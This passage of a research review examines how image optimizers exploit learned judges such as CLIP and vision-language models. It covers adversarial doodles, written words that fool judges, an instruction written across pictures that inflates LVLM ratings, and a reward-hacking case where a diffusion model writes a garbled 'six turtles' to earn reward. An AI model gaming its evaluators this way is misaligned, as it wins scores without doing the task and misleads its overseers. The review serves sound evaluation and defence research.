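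A much harder test of the same program produced very different results. *SEVA* (Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which 1,481 people labelled 8,192 CLIPasso sketches of 128 kinds of object. They could type up to five guesses per sketch, each of which had to match one of 1,854 labels. Other people labelled human sketches of the same photographs in the same way. The people drawing had 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds per sketch, while CLIPasso had 4, 8, 16 or 32 strokes.

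Mukherjee and colleagues found that CLIPasso's sketches were about as recognizable as human ones at the matching level of detail. Only 19.9% of the labels people gave the 32-second human sketches were exactly right, as were 3.1% of those for the 4-second sketches. Without the human sketches for comparison, similarly low rates for CLIPasso's sketches would have looked like proof that it was exploiting CLIP. Many of the wrong labels for human sketches were close in meaning to the right one, so counting only exact matches understates what people understood.

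People gave similar labels, including wrong ones, to detailed sketches by CLIPasso and by humans, but their labels for sparse sketches diverged. A tighter limit on strokes therefore made CLIPasso's drawings less like human drawings in what they brought to mind. Limiting CLIPasso to four strokes is different from limiting people to four seconds, which may explain some of the divergence. Still, the result counts somewhat against the idea that fewer strokes push an optimizer toward human ways of drawing.

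### When another network stands in for people

Asking people is slow, so researchers often use a held-out judge instead. The table in Mihai and Hare's follow-up shows how misleading this can be. When an ImageNet network and the perceptual loss guided the optimizer, people picked the right class 55.6% of the time and CLIP 24.0%. When CLIP guided it, people scored 63.3% and CLIP 96.4%. People chose among photographs and CLIP among class names, but that difference can hardly explain why CLIP went from scoring below people to scoring above them. Mihai and Hare warn that using the same model to make and assess the drawings creates a bias.

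Switching to another version of CLIP may not remove the bias. Vinker and colleagues tested sketches with a different CLIP model from the one in their loss, and with a network trained on human sketches.

| Judge | Human sketches | CLIPasso, 16 strokes | CLIPasso, 32 strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another CLIP model | 75% | 78% | 91% |
| Network trained on human sketches | 98% | 54% | 63% |

The two judges differ on whether people or the program draw more recognizably. The second CLIP model was not fully independent, because CLIPasso had used it to decide where the first strokes should go. The other network was trained on human sketches and may handle a different style badly. People did very well with the 32-stroke sketches in the easy test, so that network's 63% probably understates how recognizable the program's sketches are.

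Neither kind of judge is a safe substitute for people. Mukherjee and colleagues compared 17 vision models with people on the human sketches. A CLIP model was among the closest to people, but every model agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another.

CLIPDraw's drawings do fairly well with a held-out judge. *VectorFusion* (2022) tested them with a CLIP model and with OpenCLIP, a similar model trained on different data. Each judge chose among 128 captions for each drawing, so guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. The paper compares these drawings with images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, and with drawings from its own program, which adjusts shapes to suit Stable Diffusion instead of CLIP.

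| Pictures | CLIP | OpenCLIP | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDraw, 16 curves | 58.6% | 47.7% | −10.9 |
| CLIPDraw, 64 curves | 85.2% | 77.3% | −7.9 |
| CLIPDraw, 128 curves | 73.4% | 67.2% | −6.2 |
| 32 × 32 coloured squares, optimized for CLIP | 80.5% | 73.4% | −7.1 |
| VectorFusion, 64 shapes from a random start | 76.6% | 69.5% | −7.1 |
| Stable Diffusion images | 67.2% | 69.5% | +2.3 |

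CLIPDraw's drop could come from exploitation, or OpenCLIP may just be worse at recognizing simple shapes. Either would explain why the ordinary Stable Diffusion images show no drop. But VectorFusion's drawings lose almost as much as CLIPDraw's, although VectorFusion doesn't optimize for a CLIP score, which favors the second explanation. The difference for 64 curves is also only about ten captions.

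The coloured squares are the closest thing here to direct pixel optimization. Their scores drop about as much as those of the curves, so this test gives no evidence that curves are less adversarial than very coarse pixels. Using fewer curves didn't make the scores carry over better either, since the drop was largest with 16 curves.

OpenCLIP may overrate these drawings as CLIP does, even though it was trained on different data. Its average similarity was 0.317 for CLIPDraw with 64 curves and 0.267 for the Stable Diffusion images, but the paper calls CLIPDraw's drawings messy and their CLIP scores artificially high.

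### Tests of current drawing systems

Recent studies seldom ask people to recognize a drawing without help. *VideoSketcher* (2026) measures recognition with CLIP, which it describes as common practice. It uses the same CLIP model that rated CLIPasso's 32-stroke sketches above human ones.

Other studies ask people which drawing they prefer. *3DrawAgent* (2026) had 30 volunteers compare three-dimensional sketches by a language-model agent and two older systems for 40 prompts. The older systems received 36.67% and 16.67% of the votes, leaving about 47% for the agent. *Stroke of Surprise* (2026) asked 143 people to pick the best sketch that turns from one subject into another as strokes are added. The choices included sketches by SketchAgent, which uses a language model to draw stroke by stroke, and by the image generator Nano Banana Pro. People could also answer "Other" if no sketch was satisfactory.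 *SketchFlow* (2026) asked which sketch best resembled the prompt.

In all three studies, people judged how well a drawing fitted a description they had been given. People can often find features of a subject once they know what to look for, as they did with Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images. A drawing could therefore do well in these studies even if nobody would have recognized it without the description.

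## How much of the benefit comes from something other than the strokes?

A pixel optimizer can also make recognizable pictures with CLIP as the judge. Researchers have done this by scoring distorted copies of the image, by making coarse patterns easier to change than fine ones, and by retraining CLIP. CLIPDraw also scores distorted copies, and strokes are themselves fairly coarse, so some of the benefit credited to its strokes may come from the distorted copies or the coarseness instead.

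### Scoring distorted copies

Frans and colleagues tilt and crop each drawing so that it has to stay recognizable under distortion. Liu and colleagues, who use augmentation with an image generator, write the averaged score as

$$s_{\text{aug}}(T, I) = \mathbb{E}_{I' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid I)}\big[s(T, I')\big]$$

where π is the distribution of distorted versions of the image I. They give two reasons why this score is harder to exploit. A meaningless change now has to raise the score of most of the copies at once, and averaging also smooths out narrow peaks in the score. A real picture of a cat loses little, because it still shows a cat after a crop or a shift, and CLIP's training images already varied in colour, position and viewpoint.

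For a linear judge, averaging the score over small shifts of the image amounts to blurring the judge's weights, which removes solutions that depend on fine patterns. Suppose the weights alternate between +1 and −1 from one column of pixels to the next. An optimizer can raise the score with fine stripes that match the weights, but shifting the image by one pixel turns the gain into an equal loss, so the average gain over the two positions is zero. If the weights are instead +1 in a region 50 pixels wide and zero elsewhere, a bright patch that fills the region keeps 98% of its gain after the same shift.

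Liu and colleagues' attempt to turn a dog into a cat fits this account. Raising the plain score did not raise the averaged score by a similar amount, so the plain optimizer had found a solution that failed when the image was distorted.

CLIPDraw's comparison did not include optimizing pixels without augmentation. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested this case with a newer CLIP-type model in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They started from a grey image with slight noise and adjusted its pixels for 500 steps to match a caption, which produced mainly noise. When they repeated the test with 32 distorted copies of the image and 1,000 steps, even the ordinary model gave interpretable pictures. However, Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, show a pixel image made with augmentation and several CLIP models that has some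 structure but no coherent subject.

| What the optimizer adjusts | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes | Nonsense | Recognizable drawings |
| Pixels | Mainly noise | Anything from textures to interpretable pictures |

Without augmentation, strokes were not enough to produce a good picture. With augmentation, they clearly beat pixels in CLIPDraw's comparison, but that comparison used only eight augmented copies and 250 steps. The pixel version might have produced more than textures if it had run for longer or averaged over more copies. We can't be sure, because Croce and colleagues also used different distortions (changes of colour, shifts and blanked-out patches) and a different version of CLIP. No one has tested both strokes and pixels, each with and without augmentation, using the same judge and the same measure of success.

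As I read the table, augmentation accounts for most of the difference between nonsense and recognizable drawings. Strokes may still make it easier to find a recognizable picture with few copies and few steps, which is useful because the judge has to evaluate every extra copy.

### Making coarse patterns easier to change

Fort and Whitaker's full method, Direct Ascent Synthesis, adjusts pixels at many resolutions at once. The optimizer controls a stack of images, from a single coloured square up to a full grid of 224 by 224 pixels. The program enlarges them all to full size and adds them up:

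$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \tanh \sum_{r \in \rho} U(P_r)\Big)$$

Here $P_r$ is the image with r by r pixels, U enlarges it to full size, ρ is the set of sizes, and the tanh function keeps every colour value between 0 and 1. In each of 100 steps, the method shifts 32 copies of the sum by up to 56 pixels, adds random noise, and adjusts every layer to raise the copies' average score.

This is almost the opposite of limiting the optimizer to a few strokes. If ρ includes every size from 1 to 224, the optimizer controls about 11.3 million numbers, 75 times as many as the image has. It can still produce nearly any image, because the finest layer can do that by itself. If pictures still become more meaningful, the cause can't be that fewer images are available.

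The layers change which images the optimizer reaches first. Suppose the layer with 28 by 28 pixels is enlarged by repeating each value over a block of 8 by 8 pixels. The gradient for each value is then the sum of the gradients for the 64 pixels it covers. If all 64 pixels should become brighter by the same amount, the value changes 64 times as much in one step as a single pixel would, and the whole block changes with it. If half the pixels should become brighter and half darker by the same amount, the sum is zero and the value does not change. The coarse layers therefore speed up broad changes and leave fine patterns to the finest layers. Changing a stroke's colour has a similar effect, because one number changes every pixel the stroke covers.

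Fort and Whitaker added their components in turn. Plain pixel optimization gave an adversarial pattern, adding augmentation and several judges gave the incoherent structure already described, and adding the stack of resolutions gave a natural-looking picture. They used three ordinary CLIP models but found that one was enough. Some CLIP models worked particularly badly, for no obvious reason.

Fort and Whitaker call the shifts and noise crucial, and report that neither these nor the stack is sufficient alone. They also admit they have no complete theory of why the method avoids adversarial solutions. The step sizes explain why coarse patterns come first, but not why those patterns show a volcano.

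As further evidence, the paper reports that the power in a finished image falls with the square of the frequency, as it does in photographs, so detail half as wide carries about a quarter of the power. This rules out static, but random cloudy patterns can have the same spectrum. The pictures themselves are better evidence, because they include recognizable flags and landscapes. However, the paper has no recognition test, and the quality varies between prompts and runs.

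Others have found similar methods useful. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) describes a pixel method that uses distorted copies of the image, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and raises the resolution from 64 to 128 to 224 during the run. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) adopted Direct Ascent Synthesis because images made without it transferred poorly. In style transfer, Fort and Whitaker's stack gave more pleasing results in fewer steps than raw pixels did, although they call the comparison somewhat subjective. Kotovenko and colleagues reported much the same advantage for brushstrokes, so strokes may not be essential for style transfer either.

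### Coarse patterns that still fool the judge

If exploits consisted only of fine detail, an optimizer limited to smooth patterns would be harmless. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) tests this with photographs and an ImageNet classifier. It treats each change to a photograph as a sum of waves and lets the attacker use only the longest waves.

The attack always succeeded with 2,352 adjustable numbers, fewer than a typical CLIPDraw drawing has. The table compares the measured lengths of the changes with the formula for random subspaces, which predicts that an attacker limited to m of d dimensions needs a change √(d/m) times as long as an attacker who can use all d. The measured lengths come from the average squared change per pixel.

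| Numbers the attacker controls | Attacks that succeeded | Length of the change, compared with all pixels | Length predicted for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2,352 | 100% | 1.6 times | 8 times |
| 588 | 95.5% | 2.4 times | 16 times |
| 147 | 56% | 2.4 times | 32 times |

The last row probably understates the difficulty, since a change that failed has no meaningful length. Smooth patterns are evidently far more useful to an attacker than random ones. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because most of a photograph's content lies in its slow waves, so a classifier learns to respond to them. Even these smooth changes were too small for people to notice.

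Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether the smaller search space could explain the success of smooth (low-frequency) attacks. They limited attackers to low, medium, high or randomly chosen frequencies, with the same number of frequencies each time. Low frequencies always worked best of the four. They had no advantage over unrestricted changes against ordinary classifiers, but often worked much better against classifiers with defences. The defended classifiers were roughly as vulnerable to smooth changes as the undefended ones.

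Two of those defences resemble augmentation. One resized and padded the image at random before classifying it, and the other sheared, shifted, zoomed and rotated it. Neither gave much extra protection from smooth changes, even though the attacker had not prepared for the distortions. We would expect this from the linear example, since a broad patch survives a small shift whether or not it means anything.

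The smooth changes in this study were visible, but people could still recognize the subject of a photograph, such as a standing woman. On images of 32 by 32 pixels, however, limiting the attacker to slow waves weakened the attack. A defended classifier failed on 54.6% of test images when the attacker could use all the waves and on 26.5% when only the slowest 4 by 4 were available. The classifier got 12.9% wrong without an attack, so the 4 by 4 limit removed most of the errors that the attack had added.

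These attacks show that smoothness doesn't guarantee meaning, but they don't show that the method in Direct Ascent Synthesis fails, because the tasks are different. The attacker starts from a photograph and may change it only slightly, so there is no room to draw a new object. The attacker also needs only a wrong label, while Direct Ascent Synthesis starts from grey, allows large changes and seeks a high average score over many noisy, shifted copies.

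Salvatore and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they started from noise and did not restrict the optimizer to small changes. In one test, the optimizer could adjust only a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, which the program enlarged before CLIP scored it. The grid contained 3,072 numbers, again slightly fewer than a typical CLIPDraw drawing. The images that scored at least 0.6 still varied in about a hundred times as many directions as natural images do. A coarse grid therefore still allows a lot of exploitation. It also allows pictures that a held-out judge can match to their captions, like the coloured squares in *VectorFusion*.

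### Retraining the judge

All of these methods leave the judge's weaknesses in place. Adversarial training tries to remove them by training the judge on adversarial examples. For CLIP, Ganz and Elad write the goal as

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,t)} \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, f(t)\big)$$

where x is an image, t is its caption, θ is the set of weights in the image network, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the two vectors are far apart. In each round, an attacker first finds the small change δ that most weakens the match between image and caption. Training then adjusts the weights to restore the match despite the change.

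Adversarial training affects the gradients that an optimizer later uses. When ε is small, the worst change of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the length of the gradient with respect to the pixels, so training penalizes the judge for being sensitive to small changes. The judge can become less sensitive to faint texture and still match pictures of dogs to their captions about as well, but it needs the outline of the dog to do so. The gradient that remains should depend more on features that people also use.

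That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Croce and colleagues hypothesize a version of it and cite earlier findings that robust networks rely more on shape than ordinary ones do. The pattern was already familiar from classifiers. *Plug-In Inversion* (2022) demonstrates its augmentations on a robust classifier because such models are typically easier to use for generating images.

Ganz and Elad applied the idea to CLIP in 2023. They allowed the attacker an average change of only about 1/255 per colour value, much less than is usual in work on robustness, and kept the text network fixed. With the resulting judge, a pixel optimizer could turn random noise into meaningful pictures, using augmentation but no generator. They also compared pixels with VQGAN on 100 photograph captions, using the robust judge for both. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, a held-out CLIP-type model gave the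 pixel images an average of 36.8 and the VQGAN images 34.3. With this judge, limiting the optimizer to a generator's pictures did not improve that score.

Two years later, Croce and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing the judge and keeping the pixel optimization the same. Without augmentation, optimizing against the ordinary model produced mainly noise, while optimizing against the robust versions produced pictures with clearly recognizable features of the caption. So with a suitable judge, pixel optimization can produce recognizable pictures without strokes, distorted copies or a stack of resolutions.

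They also measured how well such pictures transfer to other judges. For each of 100 photographs, they had the optimizer match the photograph's vector without access to the photograph itself. They then compared each result with the original using DINO, an image network with no text component. A perfect copy would score 1.

| Judge that guided the pixels | Score from that judge | Score from DINO | Score from a robust version of DINO |
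|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Robust CLIP | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

This is strong evidence that the robust judge reduced exploitation, since DINO wasn't used to make the pictures. The pictures made with the robust judge became recognizable, but that judge still overrated them, scoring them as almost perfect copies when DINO did not.

Retraining also made the robust models less accurate at ordinary classification. The loss varied with the task and the training method. When the models sorted images into safe and explicit ones, the ordinary model recognized 89.4% of the safe images, one robust version 88.6% and another 74.2%. But the robust models agreed with people more often about which of two images looks more like a third. The ordinary model agreed 87.2% of the time, and the same two robust versions 90.6% and 92.3%.

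The protection is also limited. When Croce and colleagues allowed large enough changes, their attacks defeated the robust judge every time. An optimizer that starts from a blank canvas has no limit on how much it can change the image, so meaningful gradients make exploitation less likely but don't rule it out.

### Combining the methods with strokes

Ganz and Elad tested augmentation and the robust judge, separately and together. Every test used CLIPDraw's strokes, and the held-out judges chose from 100 captions.

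| Judge that guided the strokes | Augmentation | Right caption, first held-out judge | Right caption, second held-out judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 2% | 1% |
| Robust CLIP | No | 19% | 32% |
| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 31% | 70% |
| Robust CLIP | Yes | 52% | 72% |

The effects were roughly additive on the first held-out judge's scores. The robust judge alone gained 17 points, augmentation alone gained 29, and the two together gained 50. On the second judge's scores, augmentation alone gained 69 points and adding the robust judge gained only two more. Augmentation was more effective on both measures, but we can't tell from these results whether retraining the judge is worthwhile when a program already uses augmentation.

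The benefits of augmentation and of a robust judge should overlap somewhat, because averaging a judge's output over many noisy copies of an image is a known way to make the judge more robust, called randomized smoothing. When Ganz and Elad applied it to CLIP, the gradients became somewhat more meaningful, though less so than after adversarial training. Croce and colleagues found that in pixel optimization with augmentation, robust judges still gave better pictures, with much less fine noise, than the ordinary judge did.

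We don't know what strokes add when the judge is already robust. Ganz and Elad's table has no pixel version, and their pixel pictures come from different prompts. No one has compared strokes with Direct Ascent Synthesis under the same judge and asked people to name what the pictures show. The existing evidence suggests that an optimizer can make recognizable pictures without strokes if it has augmentation along with enough steps, a stack of resolutions, or a better judge.

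There is still a good case for restricting the actions. Ganz and Elad had to retrain a network with 88 million weights on eight GPUs, which requires access to the weights. A developer who can only send images to a judge and read the scores can't do this, but can limit the optimizer to strokes and search without gradients, as Tian and Ha do with triangles. Restricting the actions also leaves the judge's accuracy unchanged for other uses.

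Augmentation and Direct Ascent Synthesis also leave the judge unchanged, so they share that advantage. But they only discourage bad images, and a longer or more skilful search might still find some. An optimizer limited to twenty black lines can never reproduce coloured static, however long it runs. This guarantee holds only while the strokes are few or simple enough, and the limit also rules out every good picture that twenty lines can't draw.

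## What can still fool the judge when every action is a stroke?

An optimizer limited to a few strokes can still fool an image classifier with three black curves. It can also write words from the prompt in its picture, which judges like CLIP tend to reward. People can read the words but see no meaning in the curves, and a check that catches one exploit may miss the other.

### Black curves that change a photograph's label

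Nara and Matsui start from a photograph that a classifier labels correctly and let an optimizer lay one or three black curves over it. The optimizer looks for the smallest doodle that makes the classifier choose any wrong label, even when the doodle moves a little:

$$V^* = \arg\min_{V} \lVert \phi(V) \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_x f_x\big(\psi(X, V; t)\big) \neq s \ \text{ for all } t \sim \mathcal{T}$$

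Here V is the list of control points and φ(V) is the doodle they produce, with 1 for each inked pixel and 0 elsewhere, so the quantity to minimize is the inked area. The function ψ lays the doodle over the photograph X after a small random distortion t, such as a shift or a rotation. The distortion applies only to the doodle because it represents the errors a person would make when copying the doodle by hand. $f_x$ is the classifier's confidence in label x, and s is the correct label.

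The optimizer lowers a loss by gradient descent through a differentiable renderer. The loss sums the logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the correct label over ten random distortions. After each adjustment, the program tests the doodle under ten new distortions and counts it as a success only if it fools the classifier under all of them. From the first success onward, the loss also includes the share of the image that the ink covers, and the program keeps the smallest doodle that passes. When the doodle was optimized for both fooling the classifier and small size from the beginning, it often never fooled the classifier.

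Nara and Matsui used doodles to attack two classifiers that sort photographs into 101 kinds of object. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, had 92% accuracy, and a vision transformer (ViT) had 95%. For each classifier, they picked 400 photographs that it labelled correctly. Twenty people aged 32 to 68 then copied the doodles that had fooled the classifiers onto the photographs freehand, mostly in everyday software such as Microsoft Paint. The ResNet-50 figures here come from the paper's table of results, and one sentence of the paper gives different ones.

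| Classifier | Curves | Successful doodles, out of 400 | Hand copies that also worked | Share of copies that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 64 | 52 | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 247 | 208 | 84% |
| ViT | 1 | 53 | 35 | 66% |
| ViT | 3 | 171 | 131 | 77% |

The exploit usually still worked when a person copied every stroke with ordinary tools and an unsteady hand, so it did not depend on a computer's precision in placing each curve.

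The attack succeeded more than three times as often with three curves as with one, though three curves still have only 24 adjustable numbers. This fits the idea that a tighter limit leaves the optimizer less to exploit. CLIPDraw's Eiffel Tower drawings fit it less well, because extra strokes brought no visible increase in nonsense. But the attack may also have improved because three curves can hide more of the photograph, which would raise the success rate even if the classifier had no odd weaknesses.

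Nara and Matsui admit that some of their doodles destroy what the picture shows. If people could no longer tell that a photograph showed a crab, the classifier's mistake would hardly be an exploit. The size penalty makes this less common but doesn't rule it out, and no one asked people to name the photographs with the doodles on them. The results also don't include random scribbles of the same size, so we don't know how many of the 247 photographs the classifier would have got wrong with any three curves drawn on them.

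The attacks are also untargeted, so any of the 100 wrong labels counts as a success. An optimizer scored by a judge has a harder task, because it needs a high score for one particular label or caption. Akten and Grierson's meerkat shows that pen strokes can achieve this too, at least with one classifier and a blank canvas. The doodles add systematic counts and show that very few strokes can be enough when any wrong label will do.

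### What the random distortions do

Optimizing over distorted copies is the same basic technique as CLIPDraw's augmentation, but here it makes the exploits more robust. Without the distortions, the computer's doodles fooled the classifiers about as often, but far fewer of the hand copies worked. When the optimizer's goal is a picture of a cat, many of the solutions that still work after distortion are recognizable cats, but when the goal is a wrong label for a photograph of a helicopter, there may be no legitimate solution, and those that still work are more robust exploits.

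Most of the doodles would not have fooled a held-out judge. Nara and Matsui took the hand copies that fooled one classifier and tested them on the other, leaving out photographs that the second classifier got wrong even without a doodle.

| Doodles made for | Tested on | Curves | Fooled, no distortions in training | Fooled, with distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ViT | 1 | 14% | 27% |
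| ResNet-50 | ViT | 3 | 13% | 24% |
| ViT | ResNet-50 | 1 | 0% | 17% |
| ViT | ResNet-50 | 3 | 11% | 20% |

The distortions raised the transfer rate in every row, but it stayed below 30%. Some of those transfers may come from doodles that obscured the photograph for any viewer, so the share of true exploits that transfer could be even lower. So the success of the hand copies doesn't mean that the doodles reflect something all classifiers share.

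Nara and Matsui had volunteers draw on screens rather than on real objects. The earlier attacks they mention include scratches that a computer draws with Bézier curves, and physical attacks that shine a laser beam at an object or cast a shadow on it. These marks also have simple shapes, though a person would aim a laser line rather than draw it.

### Words from the prompt

CLIPDraw sometimes took a shortcut by drawing readable words from the prompt. Besides the letters in its drawing of a yeti, Frans and colleagues found shapes resembling "third" and "eye" scattered through the drawing for "Third Eye", and the drawing for "Hashtag" repeated the word many times. Given the prompt "What do you look like, CLIPDraw?", it drew a smiling face followed by letters resembling the program's name.

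All of these drawings came from the version with augmentation. Augmentation did much to remove meaningless patterns, but we shouldn't expect it to remove writing, because a word is still legible after a slight tilt, and a word written in several places will survive most crops.

Frans and colleagues present the words as one of CLIPDraw's creative ways of matching a prompt, alongside a drawing for "Fast Food" that contains hamburgers, a McDonald's logo and two joggers in a race. Whether the words are an exploit depends on what the user wanted. Letters suit a drawing of a hashtag reasonably well, but someone who wants to see a yeti would presumably count its written name as a way to score without drawing one. We can't say how much the letters added to the score, because Frans and colleagues didn't erase them and score the drawing again, as Fernando and colleagues did with the marks in their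 apple.

### Why judges reward written labels

CLIP learned to read without anyone setting out to teach it, probably because it was trained on pictures and captions from the internet, where the caption for a photograph of a shop sign or book cover often repeats the words in it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) credit Alec Radford with first noticing that CLIP could read, and with proposing written words as an attack on CLIP once the group discovered that it used text to classify images.

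A written word and the object it names can activate the same neuron in CLIP. OpenAI researchers describe one neuron that responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and by activating it the researchers made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Handwritten labels in ordinary photographs often fooled CLIP too. OpenAI points out that this attack needs only pen and paper, so restricting an optimizer to pen strokes is a poor way to prevent it.

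*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on misleading labels and household robots, describes later work that traced the effect to specific attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between regions of an image. In the last layers, these heads carry written text into the summary that CLIP compares with the caption. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that editing such components makes CLIP substantially harder to mislead, without further training. A developer who can change the judge may therefore be able to weaken this exploit.

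Fort's *Pixels still beat text* (2021) reports a small experiment that compared written labels with pixel changes under the same judge, CLIP. Fort pasted handwritten class names onto small photographs. Putting the correct name on all 10,000 test images raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%, while a wrong name usually changed its answer to the class on the label. Fort could then easily switch the answer to a third class by making hard-to-see changes to the pixels of the labelled images. Changes of the same size often failed when they were confined to the label.

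Restricting the optimizer to pen strokes would remove the pixel attack, which was the stronger of the two in that comparison, although the comparison consists mostly of individual examples. The optimizer could still exploit the judge with any remaining attack that raises its score with less effort than a good drawing would, and writing a short word takes few strokes.

### Written words and recent vision-language models

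Many current judges are vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text. Many of them use CLIP's image network, so they may share its tendency to respond to words written in the picture. *Not What You Asked For* cites a benchmark called SCAM, in which the accuracy of 99 vision-language models fell by an average of 26% on photographs containing misleading labels.

In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested what about the text misleads these models. They asked two models questions about 600 pictures with misleading text, and altered the text in ten ways. Five changed only its appearance, by blurring, fading, rotating or shrinking it or changing the font. The other five changed or removed its meaning, for example by replacing the word with a vaguer one or with meaningless characters.

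| Picture | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without the misleading text | 88.92% |
| With the misleading text | 57.08% |
| Text with a changed appearance | 64.64% |
| Text with a changed or missing meaning | 86.57% |

The models evidently responded to the words' meaning rather than their appearance, so an optimizer that draws with strokes should do nearly as well with crooked letters in an odd style as with neat ones. Lu and colleagues also found that text had much less influence when it was irrelevant to the question, but words from the prompt are about as relevant as text can be.

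These tests measured wrong answers, but an optimizer maximizes scores. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 500 computer-generated pictures that matched their instructions to varying degrees and asked vision-language models to rate each match. They then wrote the entire instruction across each picture and asked again. In a separate test, they drew boxes around the main objects. The table gives the range of changes in average score across several kinds of picture.

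| Judge | Instruction written on the picture | Boxes around objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +4% to +7% | −2% to +18% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +3% to +11% | −8% to +7% |
| GPT-4o | +8% to +44% | +6% to +80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +6% to +13% | −7% to +5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +39% to +110% | −6% to +28% |

Writing the instruction raised the average score for every judge and every kind of picture. The boxes were less reliable but sometimes had a larger effect, and anyone could also draw them with a pen. With GPT-4o, boxes raised the average for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 2.05, although nothing in the scenes had improved.

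Warning the judge barely helped. When Hwang and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes that don't affect the match, the average gain from a written instruction fell from 5.8% to 5.3%. The gain was 6.0% when they asked it to reason step by step.

All the judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. GPT-4.1's gains from written instructions were already much smaller than GPT-4o's. Even a 4% gain could matter in training, because an optimizer can learn from a small difference in score if it is consistent. The researchers also chose these edits by hand, so it is unclear whether an optimizer would find them on its own.

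### Six turtles

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) give an example of a learned judge being fooled. They trained an image generator with a reward from two models. The vision-language model LLaVA described each picture, and a text model measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description contained. No person rated the pictures during training.

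When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write text loosely resembling the number instead of drawing that many animals. One picture has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. LLaVA apparently took the number from the writing, and a description that mentions six turtles fits the prompt well.

The generator was a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture over many steps instead of drawing strokes. It shows that an optimizer can turn to writing even when it has access to pixels. This one could have produced a very wide range of images but still produced words, probably because a generator trained on ordinary pictures already produces rough lettering now and then, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward. A program limited to vector shapes also learned to write its prompt into its drawings.

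Black and colleagues show the turtles as an example but don't report how common such pictures were. For their main results, they looked through the training history by hand and stopped each method before its pictures deteriorated.

### Which checks catch a written word

The doodles and the words differ most in how often they fool a second judge. Fewer than 30% of the doodles also fooled a second classifier. Words should do so much more often because so many models are vulnerable to them, so a held-out judge that can read may give the drawing the same undeserved credit.

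A recognition test with people could fail in the same way. If a scribble had "Yeti" written in the corner, people would immediately match it to the right caption in a list, and they could name it without a list by reading the word. A better test would cover the letters first, or ask how well the picture shows the subject apart from any text. High recognition rates for stroke drawings that contain words mean little if researchers do neither.

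### Describing and penalizing an exploit

People can often describe an exploit made of strokes, which is an advantage over pixel noise. After studying the doodles, Nara and Matsui wrote down a few rules. One was that three small circles on a picture of a helicopter make ResNet-50 classify it as an airplane. They then drew three circles on other photographs of helicopters, without running the optimizer again, and fooled the network. A curve on a leopard's body led to the label "mayfly", and a line on a wrench led to "umbrella". The paper shows successful examples of each rule but gives no success rates.

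Some of the doodles have a possible explanation. One covered the part of a crab that the network had relied on most, and the network then classified the image as an ant. A method that estimates which areas of an image influence a classification suggested that the network was now relying on one of the crab's legs, which looks like an ant's. This explanation is plausible, but no one predicted it beforehand, and there is no similar explanation for the three circles.

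Once people can describe an exploit, they can try to penalize it. Frans and colleagues did this in CLIPDraw with negative prompts, which are descriptions that the drawing should not match. If s is CLIP's similarity score, I the drawing, T the prompt and $N_k$ the negative prompts, the optimizer lowers roughly

$$L = -\,s(T, I) + 0.3 \sum_k s(N_k, I)$$

The drawing for "Hashtag" had fewer words and more faces like those people post on social media when "Words and text" was used as a negative prompt. Negative prompts for purple and red turned a Japanese gate mostly green. But negative prompts often had almost no effect, and Frans and colleagues never found one that improved drawings in general.

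A negative prompt relies on the same judge that the optimizer is exploiting. The penalty falls when CLIP no longer associates the drawing with "Words and text", which can happen while the drawing still contains words. The penalty also has a weight of 0.3, so the optimizer can keep a word that raises the rest of the score by more than the weighted penalty.

A separate detector avoids the first of these problems. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained an image generator against models of human preference and examined 205 failures. The generator repeatedly added garbled text that no one had asked for and made pictures look like photographs when the prompt requested another style. Because the text was garbled, the preference model may have rewarded the look of lettering rather than its meaning, whereas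 LLaVA responded to the meaning of the text in the turtle example.

A vision-language model checked for both faults during training. It could spot garbled text in a single picture, but it had to compare the picture with one from the original generator to detect the drift towards photographs. A detector therefore can't always identify a fault from the output alone, even when people can see it. The model also ignored a fault when the prompt made it acceptable, for instance when the user wanted a photograph.

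Ban and colleagues tried two ways of using the detector. One gave the generator a bonus for avoiding the faults. The other was a veto, which changes the preference reward z to

$$\bar z = z - v \max(z, 0)$$

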